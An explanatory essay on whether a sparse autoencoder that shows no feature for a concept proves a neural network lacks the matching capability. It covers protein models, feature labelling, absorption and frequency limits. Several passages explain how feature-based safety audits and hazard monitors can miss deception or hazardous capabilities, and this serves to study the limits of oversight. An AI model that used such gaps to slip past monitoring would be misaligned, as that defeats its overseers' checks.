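# Whether a missing concept feature implies a missing capability in a neural network

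## The inference from a missing feature to a missing capability

Neural networks store what they have learned in large arrays of numbers, which interpretability researchers try to translate into terms people can understand. One of their main methods splits a network's internal activity into thousands or millions of components, called features. Many features match something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a site on a protein that binds zinc. When this method produces no feature for a concept, some researchers infer that the network lacks the abilities that require that concept.

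Inferring a missing capability from a missing feature is tempting with protein models because an auditor can't question them directly. For example, ESM-2, the protein language model that *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) analyses, was trained to fill in hidden amino acids, and it outputs only predictions of amino acids. Suppose an auditor has to establish whether such a model can recognise the active sites of enzymes, the few residues (amino-acid positions) where the chemical reaction takes place. The auditor lists the model's features, compares each one with a database of annotated proteins, finds none that matches active sites, and reports that the model lacks the ability.

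*RumiFold* (2026), a paper on a language model that predicts how proteins fold, includes such an inventory. The researchers extracted dictionaries of 16,384 features and compared them with the annotations of 100,000 proteins in Swiss-Prot, a curated database. They then counted how many of 179 domains, repeats and motifs, 141 binding sites and 69 active sites had a feature of their own. They did not conclude that the model lacked the remaining concepts, though a hurried auditor might. They also warned that the feature labels are descriptions, because they had not removed or added any feature to see what changed.

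### Activations, directions and superposition

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for each position in the input (a fragment of a word, or one residue of a protein). In the smallest version of ESM-2, the list has 320 entries. It can be treated as an arrow in a 320-dimensional space, so it has a direction.

The linear representation hypothesis connects these directions with meaning. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each property $i$ has its own direction $W_i$ and the activation is a weighted sum,

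$$x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$$

where the weight $x_i$ gives the strength with which property $i$ is present. If a residue binds zinc, the network adds one arrow; if the residue also sits in a membrane, it adds another. Elhage and colleagues give reasons to expect this. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly encoded property in a single step. There is evidence too, the best known being that in some models the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen".

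People often confuse two versions of the hypothesis. Good evidence supports the claim that many concepts have directions. To infer a missing capability from a missing feature, the auditor needs the much stronger claim that every concept a network uses has one.

A network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of 320 dimensions has at most 320 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, and a network can use those too. Because they are not exactly perpendicular, a reading along one direction picks up a little of the others. This interference stays low if the features are rarely active together.

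Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this trade-off in a tiny network that had to represent five artificial features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. An auditor hopes to detect cases like the dropped features, which the network does not represent at all. But an auditor who inspected the pentagon's two dimensions one at a time would not find five clean features, and could wrongly conclude that some were missing.

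### The sparse autoencoder

To get at superposed features, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose task is to rebuild activations from a few active entries out of a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied one to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Their version has two steps. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into one strength per feature:

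$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A decoder then adds up the directions $d_i$ of the features, each weighted by its strength, plus a constant $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

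The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the other penalises heavy use of features, and the constant $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths, which in *RumiFold* is 64 out of 16,384. Dictionary sizes vary widely. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* expands the 320 numbers of ESM-2 into 10,240 features, while Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on a typical word fragment.

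A dictionary of three features in two dimensions is small enough to work through by hand. Let the directions point 120 degrees apart:

- zinc-binding site: $d_1 = (1,\ 0)$
- active site: $d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87)$
- membrane segment: $d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$

Let the encoder use the same directions ($w_i = d_i$), with $b_i$ and $c$ at zero and $\lambda = 0.1$. A residue that binds zinc with strength 2 and has neither of the other properties has activation $(2, 0)$. The three weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the strengths are 2, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect even though three features share two dimensions, and the loss is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$.

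Another residue binds zinc with strength 2 and belongs to an active site with strength 1. Its activation is $(2, 0) + (-0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, 0.87)$, and the weighted sums are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Only the zinc feature is active. The active-site feature is zero, even though the network encoded that property in the activation. The loss is 0.90, of which 0.75 is reconstruction error. Strengths of 2, 1 and 0 would reconstruct the activation perfectly and lower the loss to 0.30. The encoder does not produce these strengths because it can only compute one weighted sum per feature and set negative sums to zero.

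The encoding step is one of several places where a search can go wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also lists the choice of representation, the constraints on the dictionary and the data used to train it. It adds that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which is a separate goal from recovering a particular structure. The loss has no term for active sites, so if a feature for them appears, it is because that feature helped reconstruct activations using few features at a time.

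### Concept, feature and representation

A concept is a property of the input or the world that people can name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, specify concepts in ordinary language. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of data points, such as all the residues that bind zinc. Under this definition, a network can match a concept to different degrees, which they call detection, separation and approximation, from weakest to strongest.

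From here on, a feature means one unit of a learned dictionary, with a direction and a strength on each input. It may or may not match a concept. The labelling rule in *RumiFold* assigned Swiss-Prot labels to only 13.7% of the features in one of its dictionaries. Some of the rest may track properties that nobody has entered in the database or thought of. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a protein-folding network might discover some important chemical structure that people do not at first understand.

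A representation is the network's encoding of a concept in its activations, whatever shape that encoding has. It exists whether or not anyone trains a dictionary.

The literature does not always distinguish the last two. Elhage and colleagues use "feature" to describe the network itself, meaning a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The sentence "the model has no feature for active sites" can therefore describe the network or the dictionary, but an auditor observes only the dictionary. Reading the sentence as a claim about the network makes a missing capability seem to follow almost directly, and much of the inference's appeal probably comes from confusing the two readings.

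### What counts as a capability

"Capability" needs to be defined as carefully as "feature". Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from a familiar idea in the philosophy of human abilities, that someone can do a thing if they would succeed at it when they tried. To avoid relying on a language model's intentions, they replace trying with a condition on explanation. On their account, a model can do X if there are background conditions under which, across the relevant inputs, its output reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at X.

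Harding and Sharadin's example of addition shows why they want the extra clause. If a model is told to answer 57 to every question and is then asked for 23 plus 34, its answer is correct but is no evidence that it can add. They propose varying the input. An output directed at addition should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded. The model's 57 fails this test because it does not change with the numbers.

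Background conditions include the prompt and the procedure for sampling an answer. A model that fails under one prompt and succeeds under another had the ability in both cases, just as an expert on Ming vases is still an expert in a badly lit room. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a modest set of examples, changes the network's parameters and so, on this account, produces another model. Harding and Sharadin still accept it as indirect evidence, because if very little training is enough for a model to show an ability, the original model probably had it already.

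This suggests three grades of capability. A network may show an ability unprompted in ordinary use, only with good prompting, or only after light fine-tuning. (A protein model takes no instructions, so "prompting" it means choosing what to feed in and how to read the output.) How much an auditor claims by denying a capability depends on the grade. Anyone can check that a model does not do X in ordinary use by running it, without an inventory of features. The claim that light fine-tuning would not bring out X is far stronger and much harder to test from outside. It is also the claim that matters once a developer has published a model's parameters, since anyone can then fine-tune it.

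*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports a test of Evo2-7B, a model of DNA sequences whose developers had filtered its training data for safety. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled examples, on the model's hidden layers. With only 37 training examples, the probe predicted the virulence of influenza viruses 77% better than the best probe on a general-purpose language model. Strictly, this result concerns representation, because a probe reads information out of a network without making the network do anything. But it suggests that a model may need little further work to gain an ability, even if its ordinary outputs don't show that ability and its developers left relevant data out of its training.

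### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the auditor's reasoning about a capability and the concept it calls for runs as follows.

1. **Need premise.** If the network has the capability, it represents the concept.
2. **Form premise.** If the network represents the concept, the representation is a single direction in activation space, from which a linear readout can recover the concept.
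3. **Recovery premise.** If there is such a direction, the trained dictionary contains it as a feature.
4. **Recognition premise.** If the dictionary contains that feature, the search identifies it as the one that stands for the concept.

The search identified no such feature. Therefore the network lacks the capability.

The argument is valid. "If A then B" is true in exactly the same cases as its contrapositive, "if not B then not A", so one can run the list backwards. The search came up empty, so by the recognition premise the dictionary has no feature for the concept. By the recovery premise there is then no direction for it, by the form premise no representation, and by the need premise no capability. In symbols, with $C$ for the capability, $R$ for the representation, $D$ for the direction, $F$ for the feature and $S$ for a successful search:

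$$C \to R \to D \to F \to S, \qquad \neg S \ \therefore\ \neg C$$

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts that the search found nothing but rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The conclusion is sometimes false. Claude 3 Sonnet could name London boroughs for which Templeton and colleagues found no feature, so at least one premise was false in that case, though the example doesn't show which.

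The premises can fail independently and for different reasons. The need premise fails if a network gets the right answers through many small dispositions, with no internal stand-in for the concept (philosophers speak of tacit knowledge). The form premise fails if the concept is laid out along a curve. The recovery premise depends on the SAE and its training. In the worked example, a residue from a membrane segment with strength 2 has an activation of about $(-1, -1.73)$. If the membrane feature is deleted, both remaining features are zero and the entire activation becomes reconstruction error. The premise also fails if the direction exists at a layer that nobody decomposed. Templeton and colleagues, for example, trained their dictionaries on the middle layer only. The recognition premise depends on people and their databases. *RumiFold* counts a missing Swiss-Prot annotation as a negative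 example, so a feature that correctly responds to unannotated active sites gets a worse score.

The auditor is asking about one concept, so the premises need to hold only for that concept. This helps little in practice, because to check directly that the dictionary would contain a direction for active sites, the auditor would first have to know whether the network has such a direction, which is what the inventory was supposed to help find out. The auditor therefore has to rely on other cases, in which someone knew by independent means that the capability was present and then looked for the feature.

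### Who relies on the inference

The most ambitious use of the idea is a proposal to show that AI systems are safe by enumerating their features. Elhage and colleagues want to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Tests on sample inputs cannot establish this, but a complete list of features might, because it would allow a claim about all the basic units of the network's computation at once. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes a complete set of features as "a hook to enumerate over" and calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

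The proposal, however, is more careful than the auditor's report. In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues say that a full enumeration would make it easy to claim that there is no "deceptive behavior" feature, but that this is not quite what they want, because a model that represents the world will represent the bad behaviour in it. They suggest the subtler claim that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, the connected parts of the network that carry out particular computations. This version gives up the need premise's simple link between concept and capability. It depends even more on recovery and recognition, because a single overlooked deception feature would undermine it.

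In biology, Kendiukhov (2026) inferred a limit of two single-cell models from inventories of their features and stated it in the paper's title, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*. *VFUSE* (2026) trained an SAE on RFdiffusion3, a protein design model, found individual features that respond selectively to hazardous structures, and proposed the method for monitoring and "interpretable auditing".

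A monitor that raises an alarm when a hazard feature becomes active relies on an existence claim, that the dictionary contains a feature that tracks the hazard. Researchers can verify this claim by checking what activates the feature and what changes when they alter its strength. Templeton and colleagues did both for their Golden Gate Bridge feature, and their result holds regardless of how many other features they missed. An audit that clears a protein design because no hazard feature was active relies on an exhaustive claim, that the dictionary contains every relevant feature, and studying the features already found cannot establish that.

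Finding a feature supports only limited conclusions about a model. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for deception and power-seeking, caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The claim that a search has found every feature is even harder to support. The researchers describe their own set of features as incomplete. Their dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations of one layer, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of ten million word fragments.

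Peng and colleagues argue that, in applications, SAEs have done well at finding concepts that nobody had specified in advance but have done worse than simpler methods at detecting a concept chosen beforehand. An auditor who starts with a list of concepts and looks for a feature that matches each one is therefore using SAEs for the task they do less well.

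## Whether the search would recognise the feature

The recognition premise concerns the auditor's own work. Even if the dictionary contains a feature for active sites, the auditor still has to work out what that feature stands for. It is one of 10,240 unlabelled features, and the auditor has only its direction and its strength on each residue.

### Labels from examples

To label a feature in a language model, researchers usually run the network over a large body of text, collect passages on which the feature is strongly active, and ask a language model what the passages have in common. The answer becomes the feature's label. To check the label, they give it to a second language model and ask it to predict where the feature is active in new passages.

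*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to score those predictions. In "simulation", the second model guesses the feature's strength on every word fragment, and the score is the correlation between its guesses and the true strengths. In "detection", it sorts whole passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the right fragments have been marked within a passage. "Purity" measures whether strong activations occur only with the concept.

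The scores depended heavily on the random draw of example passages. When the researchers changed only that draw, the ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. This held for every score except fuzzing, which was unreliable in other ways. The averages over all features hardly changed, so checking only the averages would have missed the problem. An auditor who trusts only high-scoring labels would therefore search a different set of features with each draw.

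### Scores against annotated data

Protein researchers have an alternative, because curators have already marked many active sites and binding sites in Swiss-Prot. The auditor can treat each feature as a detector and count its hits. Precision $P$ is the share of the residues activating the feature that carry the annotation. Recall $R$ is the share of the annotated residues that activate the feature. The F1 score combines them, and is low if either one is low:

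$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A common rule counts a concept as found if at least one feature has an F1 above 0.5. Suppose the database marks 120 residues as active sites, and a feature is active on 50 residues, 40 of them marked. Its precision is 0.80, which is very good for something as rare as an active site, but its recall is 0.33 and its F1 is 0.47, so the inventory lists active sites as absent. Under this rule, even a feature with perfect precision fails if it covers a third of the concept or less, as can happen when several features each cover part of it.

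Suppose that six of the ten apparent errors were real active sites that nobody had annotated. If a curator adds them, precision rises to 0.92, recall to 0.37 and F1 to 0.52. The concept now counts as present, although neither the network nor the dictionary has changed.

How one counts recall can matter even more. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, developed the method that later protein studies used. They scaled each feature's strength from 0 to 1, tried five thresholds for calling it active, kept the best, and checked the resulting matches on held-out proteins. One feature was active only on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains. These domains are hundreds of residues long, so the feature's recall, counted by residue, was 0.011, and its F1 was about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted recall by domain, so that one hit anywhere in a domain is enough. This raised both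 the feature's recall and its F1 to 1.0. Their rule seems more sensible for this feature, but the score depends heavily on that choice.

### What a coverage figure mixes

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to two sizes of ESM-2. They tested 476 Swiss-Prot concepts on about 30.9 million residues, using dictionaries of 20,480 features with 100 active at a time. In the 3-billion-parameter model, 233 concepts (48.9%) had a feature with an F1 above 0.5. In the 8-million-parameter model, 72 did (15.1%) with one type of SAE and 95 (20.0%) with another.

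Both models were tested against the same annotations with the same scoring rule, so gaps in Swiss-Prot can't explain why the larger one did so much better. The choice of cut-off doesn't explain it either. The median concept's best F1 was around 0.4 in the larger model and below 0.1 in the smaller one, so most of the smaller model's misses fell well short of the cut-off. Much of the difference probably comes from what the two models represent.

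A single coverage figure is much harder to interpret. One of the two types of SAE found 23 more concepts than the other in the same small model, so at least 23 of the weaker dictionary's misses were due to the dictionary. Simon and Zou, using their own dictionaries and a somewhat different list, had matched up to 143 of 433 concepts (33%) in that model. The model's measured coverage thus ranges from 15% to 33%, depending on who trained the dictionary and drew up the list.

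Coverage also varied by type of concept. In the larger model, about 76% of the 256 domains had a matching feature, but only 14 to 16% of the 37 motifs, which are short patterns of residues, had one. The model may know less about motifs, but a long domain is also easier to find than a short motif because one hit is enough to find a domain. Another 98 concepts, outside the categories that Parsan and colleagues list separately, had no match in either model.

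The annotations also have gaps. Simon and Zou found a feature that is active on one conserved position in a motif called the Nudix box. One protein activated it strongly but was not annotated with the motif in Swiss-Prot, so the scoring rule counted the activation as an error, although InterPro, another protein database, lists the motif for that protein. Simon and Zou also left rare concepts out of the scoring, keeping only those with more than 10 domains or more than 1,500 residues in their validation data.

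*RumiFold* instead labels a feature in its inventory only if the feature predicts the concept better than an equally large untrained dictionary does on held-out proteins. The researchers trained dictionaries on the output of ESM-C, the protein encoder that feeds RumiFold, and on RumiFold's internal memory of a protein before and after the model learned to predict protein functions.

| Concepts with a feature of their own | ESM-C output | RumiFold before function training | RumiFold after function training |
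|---|---|---|---|
| Active sites (of 69) | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| Binding sites (of 141) | 17 | 32 | 35 |
| Domains, repeats and motifs (of 179) | 37 | 50 | 64 |

An auditor with only the first column would report that ESM-C lacks 62 of the 69 active-site concepts. The RumiFold researchers also trained small classifiers, with labels, to find active sites from the same ESM-C output. Out of a perfect 1, these scored 0.71 and 0.86 in two tests on familiar protein families, but only 0.15 on new families. The comparison is imperfect, because the classifiers had to find active sites in general, while the inventory required a separate feature for each of 69 kinds. Still, the ESM-C output plainly contains a good deal of information about active sites, at least for families like those in the training data, which the count of 7 concepts does not reflect.

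Counting labelled features doesn't help either. The ESM-C dictionary had the highest share of labelled features (21.3%, against 13.7% for RumiFold after function training), but it covered the fewest concepts in every row of the table. Most of its labelled features detect protein families.

### Features that exist and go unrecognised

Labels tend to fit only a feature's strongest activations. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a feature whose strongest examples are about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seem to concern international conflict more broadly. Another feature is strongest on the Space Shuttle and weaker on other spacecraft, on uses of "shuttle" unrelated to space, and on the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. An auditor who searches the labels for "international conflict" would miss a feature labelled "nuclear weapons", even if the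 network uses it for both.

A partial remedy is to draw the examples from the whole range of activation strengths, not just the top. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that this significantly improved label scores in tests on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model.

The label can also be too broad. Strong examples show what activates a feature, but not which similar inputs fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this by having a language model write new texts resembling a feature's examples and counting how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with very good labels, 82 (about 6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation doesn't explain these failures, since people in a blind comparison judged 79% of the texts that had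 failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for genuine ones. The 6% figure also leaves out nearly four fifths of the original sample, which the researchers had excluded because the features were rare or didn't activate on shortened passages. An auditor who tries a few enzymes may therefore see no response from the right feature, even though other enzymes would activate it.

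A search can also miss a feature because its list of concepts has no entry for what the feature tracks. Swiss-Prot concepts account for less than 20% of the features that Simon and Zou extracted. One of the others responds to the hexapeptide beta helix, a structural motif that Swiss-Prot does not annotate. To describe such features, they showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, about 40 proteins per feature, with the feature's strength on each. Its descriptions predicted the strengths on other proteins well, with a median correlation of 0.72 over 1,200 features. The correlation between how well a feature matched a database concept and how well Claude could describe it was only 0.11. Many features without a database match therefore track something that can be put into words.

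A feature sometimes gets the closest available label, which may be too narrow. Simon and Zou found three features that matched the beta barrels of one family of receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. All three pass the cut-off and receive the same label, but only the first is specific to that family. The others respond to beta barrels in general, so an auditor looking for a general beta-barrel feature would find three labels for something narrower. The auditor may also be looking for the wrong categories. Researchers studying Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, first looked for black and white discs, but the network distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's.

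The third problem is that a network can encode the absence of a concept. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron does this if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs only a negative connection from a neuron that detects the concept, and another source of activation to keep it on when the concept is absent. In one of their examples, a classifier that recognises Irish setters can add up evidence for a setter and subtract evidence for the snouts of other breeds. The result is strongest when the picture contains a setter and no snout from another breed.

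Examples of strong activation can't show the second half of this, because the snouts are missing from them by construction. Hesse and colleagues therefore also looked at the image patches that activated each channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter across the image) the *least*. They took the 100 images on which a channel was most active and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, an image classifier, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with one of the least activating patches. Activations in two other image networks changed in the same direction, though the effect was small in one of them, a vision transformer.

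These experiments concern neurons and channels in image models, so whether SAE features in a protein model behave the same way is an open question. If they do, both search methods would miss features that signal a concept by being inactive. A feature active on every residue of an enzyme except the active site would locate the site perfectly, but its F1 for active sites would be zero. ReLU also outputs zero both for inputs that suppress a feature and for unrelated inputs, so the auditor would have to inspect the values before ReLU to distinguish them. Searching earlier layers could also help, because in the construction that Hesse and colleagues describe, some earlier neuron responds to the presence of the concept.

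### Labels on random networks

Automatic labels can also make a search report something that isn't there. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned weights of Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers, which left networks that can't do anything useful. They then trained SAEs on these networks' activations and had a language model label the features. In many settings the labels scored about as well as those for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word fragment new random numbers every time it appeared.

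The likely explanation is that text has plenty of structure before any network processes it, and random weights preserve much of that structure. Features of the random networks responded mostly to one or a few word fragments. A feature that is active on the word "enzyme" gets an accurate label and a high score, but it shows only that the word was in the input. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single fragments, but the label scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues criticise the scores, but say that SAEs may well capture more from trained networks than from random ones.

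Randomising the dictionary instead of the network gives a similar result. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while keeping some components at or near their random starting values. The labels for these SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

Matching features against annotations is more reliable. When Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and repeated their procedure, hundreds of features still matched individual types of amino acid, the protein counterpart of single words, but none matched a biological concept from Swiss-Prot. In *RumiFold*, the untrained dictionary had labels for only 1.1% of its features, less than a tenth of the trained one's share. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures on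 image models, and only two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. One matched features against human annotations. The other used pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, to check that the matched features switch on and off with that attribute.

Klotz and colleagues also point out that a larger dictionary has more chances to match a concept by luck, and they correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained dictionary. To be sure a reported feature is real, an auditor should do the same or raise the cut-off. But a stricter test also causes more partial matches, such as the active-site feature with an F1 of 0.47, to be reported as absences.

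## Whether the dictionary contains every feature the network has

The London boroughs are a good test of the recovery premise, which holds that the trained dictionary contains every direction the network has for a concept. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. They then looked for borough features in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million entries, and found them for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, leaving about 13 without a feature.

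To search for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five features most active on the last word fragment. Claude then wrote a description of what activated each feature, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept. A feature with the description mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would not count, but one for such physicists, "especially" Feynman, just barely would.

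The search may have overlooked features for some of the missing boroughs, for example because a feature ranked sixth or had a poor description. But this is unlikely to explain all the misses, because the search found more concepts in larger dictionaries, and a concept's chance of having a feature depended closely on how often people write about it.

### The frequency rule

Templeton and colleagues measured this dependence for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They counted how often each name appeared in text like the SAE's training text. Elements that appeared often almost always had a feature, while those that appeared rarely or not at all had none.

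The point at which a concept became more likely than not to have a feature was similar across the four categories. It was slightly below one over the number of live features, meaning features that were active at least once in a sample of ten million word fragments:

$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

| Features in the dictionary | Live features | Frequency that gives a concept about an even chance |
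|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1 million | once per million word fragments |
| 4 million | about 2.7 million | once per 2.7 million |
| 34 million | about 12 million | once per 12 million |

A concept that appears once in a billion word fragments is about 83 times rarer than the threshold for the largest dictionary. To have an even chance of finding a feature for it, researchers would need about a billion live features. If only 35% of features were live, as in the largest dictionary, they would need nearly 3 billion in total. The training data would also have to grow, in proportion to the number of features if an SAE must see a concept a fixed number of times to learn a feature for it.

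Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule comes from Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common item in a collection has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/n$. If a dictionary with $N$ live features covers roughly the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest concept it covers has a frequency proportional to $1/N$.

The rule is a problem for auditors because many of the abilities they worry about involve specialised concepts that rarely appear in ordinary text. However, it comes from only one model and from concepts with one-word names, and the counts include some errors (a search for the element lead also finds the verb). The SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's, so it is unclear which of the two sets the threshold. The rule also covers only features dedicated to one concept. A dictionary without a feature for New York City might still identify the city by combining more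 general features.

Later work supports the dependence on frequency and suggests that some SAEs do much worse than the rule implies. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations in 100 dimensions by summing features from a known list of 3,200, with about 20 active at a time. Every feature was a single direction, so the form premise was true by construction. They also gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and the correct level of sparsity.

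When some true features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found almost exclusively the most common ones. About 54% of the true features appeared more often than once in 3,200 samples, which would be the threshold if the frequency rule applied here and every dictionary feature were live.

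The SAEs nevertheless explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Even when all the true features were equally common, one design (BatchTopK) explained about 67% while recovering only 3 of the 3,200 features. A feature counted as recovered here if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0). TopK recovered 99.9% of them in this easier case, so the failure isn't inevitable, but an auditor can't detect it by checking how well the dictionary reconstructs activations.

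### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries also divide concepts that smaller ones already had into more specific features, which is known as feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler case from the language model Gemma 2 2B, where one feature responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". An auditor looking for a single "starts with L" feature would find two partial ones.

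Splitting is fairly harmless if the auditor can find all the parts. Chanin and colleagues describe a worse problem they call feature absorption. One feature in a Gemma dictionary seems to detect words that start with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short". A separate feature for "short" is active instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction.

The SAE's loss function encourages the feature for "short" to absorb the direction for "starts with S". Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activation for "short" is $s + t$, because every "short" also starts with "S". A dictionary with the features $s$ and $t$ reconstructs it by using both at strength 1, with a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. If a feature with direction $s + t$ replaces $t$, it can reconstruct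 "short" by itself at strength 1. Its direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$.

For this to work, the "starts with S" feature has to be zero on "short". The encoder can achieve that by using $s - t$ as the feature's weights:

$$(s-t)\cdot s = 1, \qquad (s-t)\cdot(s+t) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The feature is active on other words that start with "S" and inactive on "short". Both dictionaries give perfect reconstruction, so training favours the one with the gap. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in a setup like this, where one feature occurs only together with another. They also trained a small SAE on four artificial features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another.

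The researchers then checked whether Gemma uses the absorbed information. The "short" feature was only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main feature was, but it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. Deleting it hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than deleting any other feature did. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from it, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

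Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. An auditor who follows the frequency rule and trains a larger dictionary may therefore gain features for rare concepts, while the features for general concepts fail to activate on more of the examples they should cover. If protein models behave the same way, a general active-site feature could be inactive on the enzymes common enough to have their own features.

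A general feature could even disappear. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, and use only one. This description is sparser, but the larger dictionary has no feature for "blue".

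Leask and colleagues tested whether real dictionaries contain such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a large dictionary for GPT-2 Small. An "Albert Einstein" feature broke down into components for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. The second SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so the large dictionary's features are at most partly combinations of simpler ones.

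### What smaller dictionaries leave out

If larger dictionaries only split and recombined what smaller ones had, a small dictionary would at least cover everything in broad terms. Leask and colleagues tested this with a method they call SAE stitching. They added a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error tends to fall if the feature adds something new, but it tends to rise if the feature repeats something the smaller dictionary already has, because the reconstruction then includes it twice.

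For GPT-2, cosine similarity predicted fairly well whether a feature would reduce the error. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce it. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary (about 43%) were new compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest features to it in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3.

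The smaller dictionary reconstructed activations less accurately than the larger one overall, but the gap was wider where "make sure" appeared. When the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, while the larger dictionary's rose by 0.29. The 657 new features showed a similar pattern on average. The smaller dictionary missed some information that the network had encoded and described some of it too coarsely.

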